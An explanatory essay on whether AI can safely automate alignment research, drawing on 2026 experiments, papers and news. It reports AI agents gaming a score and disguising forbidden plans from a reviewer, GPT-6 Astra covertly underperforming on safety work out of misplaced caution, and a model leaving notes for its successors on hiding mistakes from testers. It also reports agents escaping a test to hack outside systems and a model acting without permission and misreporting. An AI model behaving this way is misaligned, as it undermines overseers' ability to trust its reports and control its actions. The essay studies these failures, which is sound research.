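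Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* answers the ordering problem by proposing a more modest first goal, AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building this cannot be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because anyone who could build a safe superintelligence could also build this. So if people can solve the whole problem alone, they can also solve it with AI's help, and probably faster. This is a good argument for trying, but it does not show that people would know whether they had succeeded.

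### Ten failures with a score

The best evidence for the plan comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults included sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests, and the agents shared their findings. The score for one test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

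(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method that helped on only one test scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

| Check on the best methods | Result |
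|---|---|
| A safety test the agents never saw | Better than the original model on all ten faults |
| The same method on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The gains remained |
| Automated audits that simulate longer conversations | Safer in almost every comparison |
| Comparison with ideas from 28 human researchers | Agents ahead on all seven faults compared |

The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, but the comparison favours them. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to test and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which scored well partly by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve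 their results.

A second experiment comes closer to the plan because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the model Anthropic released. The result is impressive, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on a general index of ability. Nobody has tested whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

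The agents also cheated, and a monitor caught 39 methods out of 1,601 that broke the rules. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true number may be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases and the final reviewer was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8.

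### Research without a score

Carlsmith expects AI to do best at work that people can check with a measurement, an experiment or a proof. He is less hopeful about what he calls conceptual research, in which people must rely mostly on thinking about the question. In safety, this includes forecasting what a future system might do and deciding whether a model's answer counts as deception.

Choosing which project to pursue also takes this kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested it with 92 pairs of research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced safety researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only judgements the researchers were confident about, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The paper estimates that another researcher would prefer the higher-scored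 proposal 77 percent of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Baig and colleagues could say only that Fable 5 was narrowly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leading models at ordinary tasks, scored close to chance. Almost all the models tested were within two standard deviations of it.

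The test has weaknesses. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model did very little thinking before it answered. The test also measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, when the two proposals answered different questions, which suggests that models may be judging how well a proposal fits its question rather than how good it is. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

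Poor judgement could do more damage than an obvious failure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps to align the next. If the agents find no solution, the developers know this and can stop, but if the research contains an error that neither people nor AI notice, the developers deploy a dangerous system believing it to be safe. This could happen even if no agent were working against them.

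Early successes could make such an error more likely to go unnoticed. Implicit Assumptions' *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that people, who already miss errors in what models write, might become complacent if handing over research seems to go well at first. Success with the ten faults in Anthropic's experiment could have this effect, because researchers already knew how to measure those faults.

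### A model that did less for safety researchers

In August 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was giving up on workable solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, one project meant to evaluate sabotage by AI models stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, presenting one as safety research and the other as capabilities research. Astra got considerably less done on the safety versions, mostly without disclosing that it was holding back. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

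The most likely explanation for Astra's shortfall is misplaced caution. Safety researchers often ask a model to attack a system or to train another model to misbehave, and the shortfall was concentrated in tasks where Astra's written reasoning contained ethical doubts. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes Marcus Williams, who suggests that the model finds such tasks "sketchy" but does not want to refuse openly. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that did not appear in the reasoning.

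The model's motive matters less to the plan than its failure to say that it was holding back. A researcher who gets an open refusal can use another model, but one who gets a deliberately weak attempt may conclude that a good idea does not work. The episode also shows that a model can slow safety research relative to capabilities research without being hostile to it. OpenAI's paired tasks are a sensible precaution for anyone who wants to hand safety work to a new model.

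### How faults could pass to the next model

Developers use existing models to write training examples for new models, grade the new models' answers and write the software that trains them. A fault in an existing model could pass to a new one in any of these ways.

A model can pass on a trait to another model through training data that never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one example, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. After this training, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student came from the same base model or closely matched ones.

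One proposed explanation is that a model's predictions are entangled, so training it to favour certain numbers also makes an unrelated word more likely. Models with a common origin would share these accidental links. Developers often train a model on text from a closely related one, so the fact that the effect is limited to related models gives them less protection than it seems to. In Anthropic's experiment, 74 percent of the agents' methods used text written by the model being fixed.

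Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. LoRA is a training technique that uses little computing power because it leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions, the text a model receives before every conversation. The next table shows how often one student mentioned wolves when asked for its favourite animal, using the same add-on size throughout. Before training, it mentioned them 8.9 percent of the time.

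| Name in the instructions during training | Name in the instructions during the test | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | No instructions | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | No instructions | 13.0% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way for traits to spread. That is reassuring for developers who train whole models, though a tendency to deceive may not spread in the same way as a fondness for wolves. The table also shows that a trait can dominate under one set of instructions and be nearly invisible under another, so a developer who tests only one setting could miss it.

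Using AI graders is more worrying, because a grader may share the fault it is supposed to find. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a study by Fornasiere and colleagues of activation oracles, which are models trained to report what is happening inside another model. The researchers built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to detect the other's fixation but miss its own. A developer who uses one family of models for everything could therefore have an auditor that misses the faults it shares with the model it audits.

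Shared blind spots make extra checks much less useful. If three independent reviewers each miss a fault 10 percent of the time, all three miss it in 1 of 1,000 cases. If the reviewers are copies of one model and always miss the same faults, all three miss a fault in 1 of 10 cases.

Faulty grading can also teach bad behaviour. While looking for the cause of Astra's silent underperformance, OpenAI found a grader that in some tests scored quiet withholding above both open refusal and a full attempt, but could not establish that this was the cause. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find. It learned to cheat on other graded tasks as well. In ordinary conversations it behaved no worse than the normal model, unless the researchers made it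 look as if someone was grading the conversation. This is a concern for automated safety research, because the agents work towards a score, as they did in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

The software and files that surround a model can carry faults too. If an AI-written program wrongly discards evidence of a problem, developers who reuse the program will overlook the same problem in the next model. In a more direct case, Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, repeatedly left instructions for later versions of itself on how to hide mistakes from testers.

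Whether a fault inherited from an earlier model grows or fades depends on how much training amplifies it and how much checks remove. In a hypothetical case where training doubles a bias in each generation and checks then remove 60 percent of it, the bias shrinks by a fifth each time and is down to about a third of its original size after five generations. If the checks remove only 40 percent, the bias grows by a fifth each time and is about two and a half times its original size after five. Independent checks matter because a grader that shares the bias will remove less of it, which can be enough to make the bias grow.

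### Does AI help capabilities research more?

If AI speeds up both safety and capabilities research, people become safer only if safety research keeps pace. Capabilities researchers have an advantage because they can usually measure whether a model has improved. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that this advantage may be permanent, because developers can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue or factory output but can judge alignment only by fallible human opinion. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt at a more capable model, but perhaps not from a failed attempt at alignment.

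A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that AI works 20 times as fast as people, but that a share h of each project needs human judgement and takes as long as before. The project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/20).

| Share that needs human judgement | Speed-up with AI 20 times as fast | Speed-up with infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 10 |
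| 20% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 40% | 2.3 | 2.5 |

If capabilities research matched the table's first row and safety research matched its last, AI would speed up capabilities research three times as much as safety research. Faster AI would widen that gap. Safety researchers would gain more from better ways to check AI's work, or from more people able to check it, than from faster AI.

Carlsmith accepts that safety research may be harder to automate, but gives reasons for hope. Much safety research is ordinary experimental science, which people have long known how to evaluate. AI could run many experiments on methods of supervision, which would make it easier to trust AI with the conceptual questions later. The difficulty of judging AI's work also holds back capabilities research and most other valuable uses of AI, so companies have a commercial reason to overcome it. Carlsmith doubts that this incentive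 is enough, because the solutions could arrive too late, when AI is already improving very quickly.

The evidence from 2026 supports the worry more than the hope, though it is far from conclusive. Agents made real progress on tasks where their results could be scored, which suggests that safety researchers can use much more AI help than they do now. But Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, whereas a fault that appears only after an agent has worked independently for days takes days to observe even once.

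Safety researchers also have to keep rebuilding their tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that one generation of models may easily recognise that a test is artificial, even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation. In one example of using current models to make later ones safer, OpenAI now uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour that fixed tests miss.

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, a measure of how much a model can contribute to AI research. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That is a bad trait in a research assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said more generally in September that "progress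 in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

How companies divide their resources will probably matter as much as what the models can do. A developer can give safety researchers a larger share of its computing power and its best models, and can delay capabilities work, as Anthropic has begun to do. A six-week delay helps more if agents can run thousands of useful safety experiments in that time, but much less if a few people then have to judge all the results.

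### Use inside a company and public release

A model can help with safety research without being released to the public, because researchers inside the company can use it. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI staff discovered Astra's underperformance two weeks before the first customers got access. This help is therefore not in itself a reason for public release, though advocates of early deployment sometimes treat it as one.

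OpenAI wrote that its limited trial of a long-running model in 2026 had reinforced the value of iterative deployment, although only its own staff used the model. In September the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because internal tests found that it sometimes acted without permission and did not report its actions accurately (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). Researchers could still study the model without exposing the public to the risk.

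Unlike internal use, release lets independent researchers test a company's claims and brings in revenue that can pay for safety work. In September, a MIRI employee complained publicly that Astra made subtle mistakes in work for the institute, before OpenAI published its findings in November. That was one user's impression, but OpenAI could not have kept such reports to itself. Companies could get much of the same scrutiny without a general release by giving selected outside researchers early access, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

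A model can cause harm even when a company uses it only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face's systems, according to Bensinger. In September, another OpenAI model got onto the internet during training, although the company had meant it to work offline. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* now applies some of the company's safety requirements to internal development as well as to release.

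Internal use also feeds both of Carlsmith's loops, since the same model can help both safety and capabilities researchers. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research suggests a way to separate the loops. If safety researchers can use the model from the first day, they get a two-week head start, and a longer wait would extend it. This would work only if the company had already checked that the model was safe enough to use internally and that it used its abilities as fully on safety research as on other work.
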